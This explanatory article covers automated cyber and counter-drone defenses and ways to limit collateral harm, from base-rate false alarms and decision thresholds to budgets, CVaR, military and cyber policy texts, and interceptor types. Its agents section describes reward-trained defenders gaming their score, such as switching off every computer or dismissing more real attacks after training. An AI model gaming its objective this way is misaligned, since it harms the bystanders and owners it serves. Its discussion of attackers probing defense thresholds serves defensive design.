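# Defensive AI systems constrained to minimize collateral effects

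## What collateral effects are and why automated defenses cause them

An automated defense detects an attack and acts against it without waiting for a person to carry out each step. Some jam drones or shoot them down. Others block network traffic, delete hostile files or cut an infected computer off from its network. Organizations use them because attacks often move faster than people can respond. But automated defenses also make mistakes quickly, and those mistakes can harm people who have nothing to do with the attack. Work on limiting that harm draws on weapons engineering, computer security and research on safe machine learning, and some of it now concerns defenses against AI systems.

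A case from the spring of 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. In April, DigiCert, a company that issues the digital certificates computers use to recognize genuine websites and software, revoked 60 certificates after a security incident. Microsoft quickly added logic for detecting malicious certificates to its antivirus program, Microsoft Defender, but the logic was too broad. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the April 30 update flagged DigiCert's legitimate root certificates, on which trust in its other certificates depends, as a Trojan, and that administrators found them missing from some Windows machines. Some organizations mistook the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt entire computers. *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026) includes DigiCert's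 statement that the certificates were sound and that a corrected update should restore any that Defender had removed.

A collateral effect is harm that a defensive action does to anyone or anything other than the attacker or the attacking system. The defender is the automated system that detects the attack and responds to it. A bystander is any person, machine, service or AI agent that is not part of the attack but that the response can harm.

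This engineering definition is broader than the one in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* distinguishes harm that is an "unintended and merely foreseen side effect" of pursuing a good end from harm used as a means to that end. Deleting the root certificates was not a side effect in that sense, because deletion was the purpose of the action and the mistake was in identifying what the certificates were. The engineering definition includes both side effects and mistaken deletions like this one, because the distinction made no difference to the certificates' owners.

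An attacker and bystanders can use the same machine, so shutting out the attacker can also harm the bystanders. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues describe a break-in at an American supercomputing center in November 2021. The attacker entered a database server through an account with no password and used it to scan other computers. Analysts cut the server off about three and a half hours later to stop the attack, but doing so would also have cut off any researcher who needed the server that morning.

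### Three routes to the same harm

In the simplest case, the defender hits the wrong target. In February 2026, US border officers fired an anti-drone laser at what now appears to have been a party balloon (Public Radio East, 2026).

A defender can also hit the right target with too much force. For example, a firewall rule might block a whole office to stop one laptop, or a missile's fragments might fall on a street. A better detector would not prevent this harm, because the target was identified correctly. Officials worried about the border laser's reach as well as its aim. DW attributes the closure of El Paso's airspace to concern that the system could endanger air traffic.

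The last way a defense can cause collateral harm is through dependencies. Even when the defender hits the right target with a proportionate action, it can harm whatever depends on that target. It is easy to underestimate how far this harm can spread. Paganini (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine*, describes a German hotel whose chlorine alarm sent its alerts by email. When Microsoft's email service failed, the alert never arrived. That outage came from a latent software defect, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, and not from a defense. But a defender that shut down a mail server to stop an intruder would block such an alert too, and nothing visible on the server would show that a swimming pool's chlorine alarm depended on it.

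One incident can involve all of these. The certificates were the wrong target, rebuilding a computer was far more than the situation needed, and losing a root certificate disrupted trust in things nobody had flagged.

### The loop

Every automated defense, whether it guards an airfield or an office network, runs through roughly the same steps: detect, identify, decide, act, check.

Detection picks out events that may matter from a stream of mostly unimportant ones. The stream is large even for a small organization. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a simulation, modeled on Google's published infrastructure, in which 200 people and 23 services generated about 415,000 log events a day. Identification then determines what the event is, such as whether an object is a drone or a balloon, or whether a person is a thief or an employee working late. Errors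 in these two steps lead the defender to pursue the wrong target.

At the decision step, the defender chooses an action, does nothing, or refers the decision to a person. Excess force usually arises here, because the defender picks a drastic measure when a mild one would have worked, or has no mild one available. Harm through connections also arises here if the defender has no record of what depends on the target. Many organizations involve people in this step. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) expects them to automate responses to well-understood threats that the system recognizes with high confidence, and to require approval for unexplained anomalies and for anything that restricts access.

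In a physical defense, an effector such as a net, jammer, laser or missile carries out the action. In a cyber defense, the effector is a response action, such as blocking traffic, isolating a machine or restoring it from a clean copy. An imprecise effector can do excess harm even when the decision was sound. The last step is to check both whether the attack has stopped and whether anything else has broken. A defender that checks only for the attack will record the deletion of a legitimate certificate as a success. Harm that spreads keeps growing until someone checks for it, and how much of it becomes permanent depends on whether the action can be undone. An update can restore a deleted certificate, but a missile strike can't be reversed.

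### Why most alarms are false

A false positive is an alarm or an action against something harmless. Even an accurate detector can produce far more false positives than true alarms when the base rate, the share of observed events that are attacks, is low.

Suppose that one event in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless and it flags 999. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are right, or about 9%. In general, with base rate r, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the probability p that an alarm is right follows from Bayes' rule:

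p = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

Catching every attack would raise p only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records were hostile. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson made clear that his inputs were assumptions, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found the fallacy still in effect two decades later.

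Measurements from a working security center are rarer. At the supercomputing center, Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. Only 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, belonged to attacks that succeeded. Most of the rest were correct detections. At least 27% were real attempts that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The remaining 24% had no clear cause. An automatic blocker handled 44.9% of all alerts, including benign triggers that made up 17.5% of the total. So nearly four in ten of the alerts it handled, under rules meant to be conservative, concerned legitimate activity, such as scans by security vendors. These results show that a detector can match its rule correctly and still flag a bystander, but they come from one center with an unusually open network, and the figures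 do not measure how much harm the blocks did.

Making the detector stricter reduces false positives, but it also misses more attacks. In Canale's simulation, rules that matched single events against known bad patterns found 73% of attacks at 4,640 false positives a day, but only 1% when the analysts' budget was 100 a day. Combining weak signals about the same person or machine found 49% within a budget of ten. A language model used as a filter removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks. Security teams make a similar tradeoff when they manually add exceptions to noisy rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examined exceptions that name a file path and found that 64.1% relied on a bare filename, which an attacker can satisfy by giving a file that name.

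### When acting pays

If alarms are this unreliable, a defender needs a rule for when to act on one. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile and B the damage that the action prevents if it is. Let K be the harm that the action does whenever the defender takes it, such as interrupted work or falling debris, and C the extra harm if the target turns out to be harmless. Against a hostile target the action gains B − K. Against a harmless one it loses K + C. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an average result of

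p·B − K − (1 − p)·C

which is positive when

p > (K + C) / (B + C)

This example compares two possible responses to an alarm about an office computer, using the earlier detector, whose alarms are right 9% of the time. The units are arbitrary.

| Action | B | K | C | Threshold for p | Average result per alarm at p = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the machine completely | 100 | 5 | 20 | 21% | −14.2 |
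| Restrict its outside connections | 50 | 1 | 2 | 6% | +1.7 |

Isolation prevents twice as much damage as the restriction, but it is still the wrong response because in ten out of eleven alarms it would cut off someone who had done nothing. The restriction does more good than harm on average. A defender that has only the drastic option must wait until its evidence more than doubles in strength, while any attack continues. Low-harm options let a defender act earlier, which is a reason to build them even for someone who cares only about stopping attacks. Isolation beats doing nothing once p exceeds 21%, but the restriction still gives the better average result until p reaches about 32%.

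Asking a person to review an alarm is also a mild action. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that investigate security incidents, notes that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct security harm. It estimates that experienced analysts recognize 85–90% of true attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. If those rates held for the alarms in the example, an analyst's confirmation would raise p from 9% to between 22% and 31%, just past the point where isolation is expected to do more good than harm. But review takes time, and B shrinks while the attacker keeps working. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes optimizing how long to wait before acting, because acting on every signal costs too much when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

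Some research uses simpler versions of the threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) divides the cost of a false positive by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a missed attack, which is the rule above with K set to zero. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) instead assigns isolation the same cost whether or not the target is hostile. With figures calibrated on a study of the casino company MGM Resorts, it used a $15 million containment cost, an expected loss of $92.58 million and a 74% chance that the weakness was exploitable, which gave a threshold of 21.9%. When the simulation lowered that chance to 45%, the threshold rose to 36% and isolation came 20 seconds into the attack, compared with 15 seconds at a threshold of 17.6%.

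The rule is only as good as its inputs. A detector's score can serve as p only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of events scored at 20% turn out to be hostile. B, K and C must be measured on the same scale, but there is no agreed way to weigh an hour of lost email against an injured person. Harm through connections is the hardest to estimate. Few people assessing the loss of a mail server would have included poisoned hotel guests. Because the rule concerns averages, a defender can follow it exactly and still occasionally cause terrible harm, so designers also set limits on the harm itself.

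### Agents and learning from reward

The threshold covers one decision, but a real incident involves a series of them. The defender might restrict a machine, watch what happens, and then either isolate it or lift the restriction. A program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, adjusting to the results, is an agent. The term AI agent now mostly refers to a system built around a large language model that can run commands, use other programs and send messages. Defenders, attackers and bystanders can all be AI agents.

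One way to produce such a system is reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding the results of its actions rather than by showing it the right ones. The system tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a score, and gradually shifts toward those that bring the highest total. If the score counts only attacks stopped, switching off every computer on the network earns full marks. Designers can also make the score penalize disruption. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) penalizes its defenders when an intruder reads or alters data and when they take a service down. Restricting a machine's connections carries half the penalty of shutting down its application.

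Training a system to raise a score may sacrifice whatever the score doesn't measure. Canale used reinforcement learning to train a small language model that sorted alerts, then tested it on types of attack that were not in the training. The model had dismissed 36% of the alerts about real attacks before this training, and it dismissed between 43% and 86% of them afterward, across six runs.

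## Writing a limit on harm as a rule a machine can follow

Someone has to write down how much collateral harm a defender may do. This collateral limit can be a rule, a penalty or a budget. Lawyers and military staffs have written such limits for human decision-makers for decades. Their texts already contain most of what a machine's limit needs, but often in words that a program can't evaluate.

### Limits written for people

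The best-known limit is in a treaty on wars between states, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. It covers defenders too, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". Article 51 contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires planners to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive.

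The duty to take precautions is separate from the duty to keep an attack proportionate. As Queguiner explains in the International Review of the Red Cross, precautions are binding even when the attack itself is lawful. A proportionate strike can still break the law if a less harmful way of carrying it out was feasible. No commander or head of government can authorize an excessive attack.

The treaty has been in force since December 1978, and 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both still accept some duty of precaution under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. But states disagree about the exact scope and wording of that duty, according to a speaker from the Israeli military who gave a personal view at a roundtable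 of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021).

The US military turns part of the legal judgment into numbers. Under its collateral damage estimation method, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2009 instruction, planners work through up to five levels of increasingly detailed analysis. They check whether anything civilian lies within the weapon's hazard radius, then look for a smaller weapon or a different fuze, and at the last level estimate civilian casualties. In several campaigns the rules of engagement set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", an expected number of casualties above which the decision went to a more senior commander. This value determined only who made the decision, so a strike below it could still be excessive. The estimates also leave out secondary explosions and passers-by the planners don't know about. The cut-off values in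 use today are not public.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, is the main American text on weapons that choose their own targets. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive gives no figure for acceptable harm. It counts "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" as a type of unintended engagement, but what is unacceptable depends on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

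Other provisions are closer to something an engineer could build. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This provides a default for when the limit and the mission conflict, which many written limits lack. The directive also rules out an easy way to comply by specifying that minimizing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

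Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before anyone fields it. Many defensive systems are exempt from this review, including those that shoot down incoming objects to protect a crewed ship or a base while an operator supervises, and those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a drone jammer might. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, but the law of war still applies.

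The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest in March 2026, but a revision is due. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have become public since. CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the weapon that hits them, which would apply the limit at the point where targets are chosen.

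### The cyber texts

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities. President Obama addressed those in October 2012 in a top-secret directive, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* (PPD-20). It required defensive operations on other people's networks to use the "least intrusive methods feasible to mitigate a threat", and responses to persistent hostile activity to use the "minimum action required".

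PPD-20 also required specific presidential approval for any operation reasonably likely to cause loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious foreign-policy consequences or serious economic impact on the country. In an emergency, the head of an agency could act without waiting for approval, but only if the action was reasonably likely not to have such consequences and was nonlethal "in purpose, action, and consequence".

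President Trump rescinded this directive in August 2018, WorkScoop reported, and replaced it with a framework that a White House official praised as much quicker. The new framework, NSPM-13, is classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites reports that it delegates some authority over cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense. NSPM-13 may since have changed, because PYMNTS relayed a report that the administration planned to review and possibly revise it. The public therefore can't know which harms now require a president's approval in military cyber operations.

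The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a public memorandum from August, is newer but narrower. It lets vetted companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under government control. The program's two directors may not approve an operation with "Critical Outcomes", meaning it is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. This definition omits property damage, economic impact and diplomatic consequences, which were all on the 2012 list. The memorandum does not name anyone who may approve a Critical Outcome. A company that finds it has exceeded its approved limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report at once.

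The directors must also approve every operation in writing. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, finds that the approval process resembles that of NSPM-13 in many respects. Written approval suits a planned operation but is too slow for a defender that must respond within seconds. PPD-20 also did not apply to what owners do on their own networks, where most automated cyber defenders work. Owners mostly write the limits for those defenders themselves.

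### Five forms for one decision

Suppose a defender has found a probable intruder on an office server. It can do nothing, throttle the server's connections to a trickle, or isolate the server completely. The figures below are averages over many similar incidents, in arbitrary units.

| Action | Loss from the attack | Disruption to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 |
| Throttle | 15 | 6 |
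| Isolate | 2 | 15 |

With no limit at all, the defender isolates the server, because it counts only the 2 units of loss.

An outright prohibition rules out an action whatever its benefits. If the rule is "never isolate a server", the defender throttles the server's traffic instead. Prohibitions are easy to check and need no estimate of harm, but they apply even when isolating a server would save the company. Their effect also depends heavily on the wording, and a rule as broad as "never disrupt a bystander" would keep the defender from doing anything.

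A weighted cost adds the two columns together after multiplying disruption by a weight w. The defender picks the action with the lowest total:

total = attack loss + w · disruption

With a weight of 1, the totals are 40 for doing nothing, 21 for throttling and 17 for isolating, so the defender isolates. With a weight of 3, the totals are 40, 33 and 47, so it throttles. The defender switches from isolating to throttling at a weight of about 1.44, and from throttling to doing nothing at about 4.17. Two engineers could easily choose weights on opposite sides of one of these points, each thinking their choice was reasonable.

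A budget caps disruption, and the system chooses the response that minimizes attack loss within that cap. A budget of 10 rules out isolation, and throttling is the better of the two remaining options. A budget of 5 would rule out throttling as well.

With ranked priorities, the defender compares actions on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. If disruption ranks first, the defender does nothing, because doing nothing causes 0 units of disruption and throttling causes 6, even though throttling would prevent 25 units of loss. This is the never-engage solution that Directive 3000.09 rejects. Exact ties are rare, so the second priority hardly ever affects the choice. Engineers can soften the ranking by treating options as tied if they fall within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 6, doing nothing and throttling would tie on disruption and throttling would win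 on attack loss, but the tolerance then works as a disruption budget.

The remaining form, a tail-risk limit, applies to the worst cases rather than the average. It only makes sense once the averages in the table are broken down into individual incidents.

### Why a limit on the average is not enough

Real incidents unfold over many steps, and the standard way to put a budget on a series of decisions is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step t the network is in some state, the defender takes an action, and the action brings a reward r(t), for instance for keeping the attacker out, and a cost c(t), here the disruption. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. The designer looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that will

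maximize E[ Σ γᵗ · r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ · c(t) ] ≤ d

The sums run over all steps from t = 0. E is the expected value, the average over everything the defender can't control, including what the attacker does. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and d is the budget. A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget.

Discounting makes delayed harm count for less. With γ at 0.99, disruption that appears 100 steps after the action counts for only about 37% of its real size. Harm that spreads through dependencies tends to appear late, so the formula understates the harm that people already find hard to foresee. Designers can avoid this by leaving costs undiscounted over an incident of fixed length.

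The expected value matters more. In the office example, a defender that may vary its choice can do better than always throttling by isolating the server in four incidents out of nine and throttling it in the other five. Disruption then averages exactly 10, and the average attack loss drops from 15 to about 9.2. The defender stays within its budget, but bystanders suffer a disruption of 15 in nearly half of the incidents.

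A limit on average disruption can permit rare disasters in the same way. Suppose that throttling usually causes a disruption of 2, but in 2% of incidents the server also carries something vital, like the hotel's chlorine alarm, and the disruption is 202. The average is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 202 = 6, the figure in the table. A budget of 10 permits this, as it would any mix of outcomes that averages 6.

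A chance constraint limits how often a harm may exceed some level:

P(disruption > h) ≤ ε

If h is 10 and ε is 5%, throttling passes because its disruption exceeds 10 in only 2% of incidents. If isolating always causes a disruption of exactly 15, it fails, and the defender throttles. This constraint is weak because it ignores how far the disruption exceeds h. Throttling would still pass if the rare disruption were 20,000. Tightening ε to 1% would exclude throttling, but with isolating also excluded, the defender could only do nothing.

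Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes the size of rare harms into account by averaging the worst cases. For throttling, the worst 5% of incidents consists of the 2% at 202 and another 3% at 2, which gives

CVaR = (0.02 × 202 + 0.03 × 2) / 0.05 = 82

The CVaR of isolating is 15. If the CVaR limit is 30, the defender can't throttle and isolates instead, although isolating does more harm on average. An owner who cares about both average harm and CVaR would need both limits, and here only doing nothing satisfies a budget of 10 and a CVaR limit of 30.

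| Form of the limit | Setting | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never isolate a server | Throttle |
| Weighted cost | Weight of 1 | Isolate |
| Weighted cost | Weight of 3 | Throttle |
| Budget, one fixed action | Average disruption of at most 10 | Throttle |
| Chance constraint | Above 10 in at most 5% of incidents | Throttle |
| CVaR | Worst 5% average at most 30 | Isolate |
| Ranked priorities | Disruption first | Do nothing |

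Researchers already use CVaR to evaluate cyber defenders, but mostly to measure how badly the defense can fail. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents in two simulated networks, ran each trained agent through 1,000 episodes, and examined the 5% tails of the results. They counted compromised machines, so the results measure how far the attack succeeded, not harm to bystanders. The same calculation would work for disruption if the simulator recorded it, but it would rest on only 50 episodes, the worst 5% of 1,000. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would most likely not appear in any of them.

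### What gets lost in translation

None of these forms means the same as "excessive". The treaty's test compares harm with the advantage expected from a particular attack, so the permitted harm rises and falls with that advantage, while a fixed budget stays the same. The closest simple equivalent is a cap on disruption per unit of loss prevented. In the office example, throttling prevents 25 units of loss and causes 6 of disruption, a ratio of 0.24, while isolating prevents 38 and causes 15, a ratio of 0.39. A cap of 0.3 allows only throttling, while a cap of 0.5 allows both. Under the higher cap, the duty of precaution becomes relevant, because isolating prevents only 13 more units of loss than throttling and adds 9 of disruption. To decide whether that is worth it, a person would want to know what is on the server, who depends on it this morning and whether a technician is five minutes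 away, but the program has only the information its designers gave it.

Words of probability cause a different problem. Under PPD-20, a response to persistent hostile activity had to be "not reasonably likely" to have significant consequences, while an emergency action had to be "reasonably likely not" to have them. Officials would probably read both as "this shouldn't go badly wrong", but a programmer has to choose a number. If "reasonably likely" means a chance of at least 20%, the rule for persistent activity allows a risk of just under 20%, and the emergency rule allows up to 80%. If it means at least 70%, the first rule allows a risk of just under 70%, and the emergency rule allows only up to 30%. The two rules set the same limit only if "reasonably likely" means about 50%, and nothing in the directive suggests that its drafters meant that.

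Another difficulty is how to weigh unlike harms against each other. Bates and colleagues object to the usual scoring of cyber defenders because it draws "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences between network states and actions". For example, the designer has to guess what fraction of the penalty for a compromised machine should apply to restoring one, and the agent is then trained on that guess. They propose a sparser score, such as one point for every step in which no machine is compromised. This removes the arbitrary weights, but it also removes any explicit penalty for disruption, which is odd if the aim is to limit disruption. Even so, they found that agents trained this way can still use disruptive actions sparingly.

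A budget implies an exchange rate between disruption and attack loss. When the office defender mixes throttling and isolating to use up its budget of 10, one more unit of permitted disruption would prevent about 1.44 units of attack loss. That is the weight at which the two actions tie in the weighted-cost version. With a budget of 5, the defender has to mix throttling with doing nothing, and the rate rises to 4.17. An owner may choose a budget without knowing the rate it implies, and should probably calculate that rate before approving the budget. Separate budgets for separate harms are still useful, since it is easier to discuss how many hours of lost email are tolerable than how many hours equal an injury.

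The list of harms can also be too narrow. PPD-20 counted serious economic impact on the United States, but it counted foreign economic losses only if they took the form of another listed harm, such as property damage or a diplomatic problem. A defender's cost function likewise gives no weight to anyone its designers forgot. Impact measures, which penalize change in general, are meant to cover such omissions.

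### Attackers who exploit the limit

Critics argue that strict limits give attackers a reason to surround themselves with bystanders if the attackers know that a defender won't act when too many bystanders are at risk.

In the worked case, suppose the intruder moves to a server that twice as many people use, so that throttling now causes 12 units of disruption and isolating causes 30. A budget of 10 now rules out both responses, and the loss from the attack rises from 15 to 40. A weight of 3 gives the same result. With a weight of 1, the defender only switches from isolating to throttling, and the loss rises from 2 to 15. The move doesn't affect the ban on isolation, which doesn't depend on the number of bystanders. The form of the limit therefore partly determines how much an attacker can gain from hiding. If a budget covers a whole day, the attacker can also use it up with low-effort fake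 intrusions before beginning the real attack.

It is less clear how often attackers behave like this. The Next Web's *President Donald Trump signs memo letting US agencies hack transnational crime groups* points out that criminal groups often share infrastructure with legitimate services and are expert at hiding among ordinary users. That makes collateral harm likely, but it doesn't show that limits cause the hiding, because criminals would blend in to avoid detection even if defenders had no limits.

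The law of war addresses the problem by placing duties on both sides. Diakonia's *Principle of Precautions in Attack*, a legal guide from a Swedish aid organization, explains that the side under attack must take feasible steps to protect its own civilians, above all by not placing military objects near civilian ones. Article 51 of the Protocol forbids using civilians as shields, but a violation does not release the other side from its own duties. Ransomware gangs won't follow these rules, but a network's owner can take a similar precaution by keeping safety alarms and other vital services off the servers that intruders are most likely to reach, so that attackers gain less by hiding there.

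One common reply to the objection is to keep the threshold secret, as governments do with NSPM-13 and most rules of engagement. Secrecy protects rules better when people apply them than when machines do, because a program that always applies the same threshold reveals it through its behavior. An attacker who can provoke responses at chosen levels of disruption could locate a threshold between 0 and 100 to within one unit in seven tries, by halving the range each time. Randomizing the threshold slows the search but also makes it harder for an auditor to tell a permitted response from a faulty one. Secret documents also leak, as the top-secret PPD-20 did in June 2013, less than eight months after Obama signed it. Secrecy also prevents bystanders from objecting to the limit.

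Another reply is to add an escalation clause, which raises the limit when the stakes are high enough or lets a named person raise it, so that no hiding place is guaranteed to be safe. If the office budget rose to 20 whenever the expected loss exceeded 30, the defender could throttle the crowded server. But in the casino simulation *From Reconnaissance to Response*, the defender isolated its target 15 to 20 seconds into the attack, and few senior officials can consider a request that quickly. If the owner delegates the decision to the machine in advance, the clause becomes a second threshold for attackers to discover. They could also trigger it on purpose by making a small intrusion look enormous, so that the defender harms its own users. Escalation is most useful in slow attacks, where a person has time to look at the evidence.

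More precise tools reduce the advantage of hiding. Suppose the defender could block only the intruder's own session, at a disruption of 3. Moving to the crowded server would raise that to 6, still within the budget, so the attacker would gain nothing. This reply seems stronger than the other two because it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance or on a quick decision by a busy official. But the defender must be able to tell the intruder's session from everyone else's, and blocking the wrong session is still a false positive. Precision can also lead the defender to act more often. If each response does a third of the harm but the defender responds five times as often, total harm rises by two thirds, so an owner who buys a more precise tool still needs a limit on total harm.

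## Physical interceptors designed to do less harm

A more precise interceptor can reduce collateral harm without delaying the defender's response. Small drones are a good test case because they appear over airports, stadiums and bases next to towns, where whatever stops the drone may also fall on people.

The US military set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in August 2025 to coordinate its counter-drone work. The task force's July 2026 handbook treats bringing a drone down as the last resort. According to *Small Drones, Big Problems* in Inside Unmanned Systems, the handbook describes methods that physically strike the drone as carrying the greatest risk of collateral damage. Sometimes defenders don't need to act against the drone itself. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, the task force's director, told CTC Sentinel (2026) about a recent case at a military installation in which a team found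 the drone's control station and caught the pilot on the ground.

### How the effectors work and what else they hit

A net interceptor is a drone that flies close to the target and fires a net to tangle its rotors. The DroneHunter F700, from the American company Fortem Technologies, finds its target with onboard radar and tows a small captured drone on a tether to a chosen spot. For a target too heavy to tow, it uses a net attached to a parachute, so the target comes down slowly and people below have time to move. When they work, both methods keep the target from falling freely. The DroneHunter's main weakness is speed. It can't chase a target that is larger or faster than itself, so it waits in the target's path for one good shot. A military exercise in October 2025 also showed that nets can have trouble capturing drones at all.

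A collision interceptor rams the target. It needs no explosive, so it produces no blast or spray of metal fragments, but at least one wrecked aircraft falls to the ground, and often two do. It fails against anything it can't catch or can't detect precisely enough to hit.

Jamming leaves the aircraft intact. Most small drones take commands by radio, and a jammer blocks them by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Depending on its programming, the drone then hovers, lands, flies home or carries on. A takeover system imitates the pilot's controller and lands the drone somewhere safe. Radio energy also spreads beyond the target. Its strength falls with the square of distance, so a jammer just strong enough to work at 2 kilometers delivers 100 times as much power to a receiver 200 meters away. Some jammers cover a whole band at once, including other users' signals.

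Neither method works on a drone that needs no radio link, such as one that follows preset waypoints, recognizes its target by camera or trails a fiber-optic cable. Ross said attacking the link works very well against commercial drones but less well against modified ones. The task force is now also looking for ways to attack parts every drone needs, such as rotors and a navigation sensor.

A laser heats one spot on the drone until something burns through or breaks. This takes time, and the laser can engage only one target at a time. Fog, rain and smoke weaken the beam. Light that misses the drone keeps going and can endanger aircraft behind it, and the damaged drone still falls to the ground.

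A high-power microwave weapon sends out a wide pulse that disrupts or burns out electronics. It works on drones with no radio link and can stop many at once. The American company Epirus reported that its Leonidas system disabled 49 drones with one pulse in an August 2025 demonstration. The wide beam is also the main collateral problem, because it can damage other electronics in its path and dozens of drones may fall wherever they are. The weapon's range is short, and shielding helps a drone survive. Fortem, which sells a competing product, calls electromagnetic pulses unproven against swarms.

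Guns and missiles reach further and hit harder, but every bullet that misses lands somewhere, and a missile also drops its own body, leftover fuel and warhead fragments. This is one reason guns are more common on battlefields than in domestic use, as Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) mentions.

Self-destructing ammunition reduces the danger from rounds that miss their target and fall to the ground. The naval Phalanx gun fires solid metal rounds, which fall into the sea. The version that American forces used to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells fires explosive 20-millimeter rounds that burst after a few seconds if they hit nothing. An unexploded 100-gram round falling at 40 meters per second would carry 80 joules of energy, while a 5-gram fragment at the same speed would carry 4. The Federal Aviation Administration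 lets certain drones fly over people only if a crash would injure them no worse than a 34-joule blow from a rigid object. Fragments can still blind someone, and a round that fails to burst leaves live explosive on the ground.

### What the military means by "low-collateral"

The purchases of 2026 go back to a requirement that the Pentagon was already testing in April 2021 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In *Joint counter UAS office plans future demos after strong first evaluation*, Suits (2021) reports that officials described a low-collateral effects interceptor as one that reduces damage and fragmentation in the surrounding area and avoids traditional munitions. Defense Daily quotes an official on places that require "minimum collateral damage". Neither description gives a limit that a tester could apply, such as a maximum falling weight, an impact energy or an acceptable chance of injury.

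More than 30 companies sent in proposals, and three flew at Yuma, in up to 16 scenarios that varied the target's direction, height, speed and flight pattern. All three interceptors aimed to stop the target's rotors:

| Interceptor | Method | What comes down |
|---|---|---|
| MIDAS (Aurora Flight Sciences) | Fouls the rotors with a payload slung underneath | The target |
| Drone-Kill-Drone (ELTA North America) | Flies into the target with a net mounted on top | Both aircraft |
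| Skylord Griffon (XTEND) | Releases a net onto the target | The target and the net |

So even the tests that defined the category allowed drones to fall to the ground. Officials said that the procedures had worked well and that they were still analyzing the data. No success rates from the event appear to be public. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon planned to choose a first low-collateral interceptor in fiscal 2022.

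In January 2026 the task force announced that it had bought two DroneHunters, its first purchase under Replicator 2, a program to protect American bases and infrastructure from small drones. *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase* (Scher, 2026) recommends DroneHunters for places where the risk to civilians must be as low as possible. The program is now called Domestic Shield. *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), says the task force has bought "numerous low-collateral defeat systems" but does not list them.

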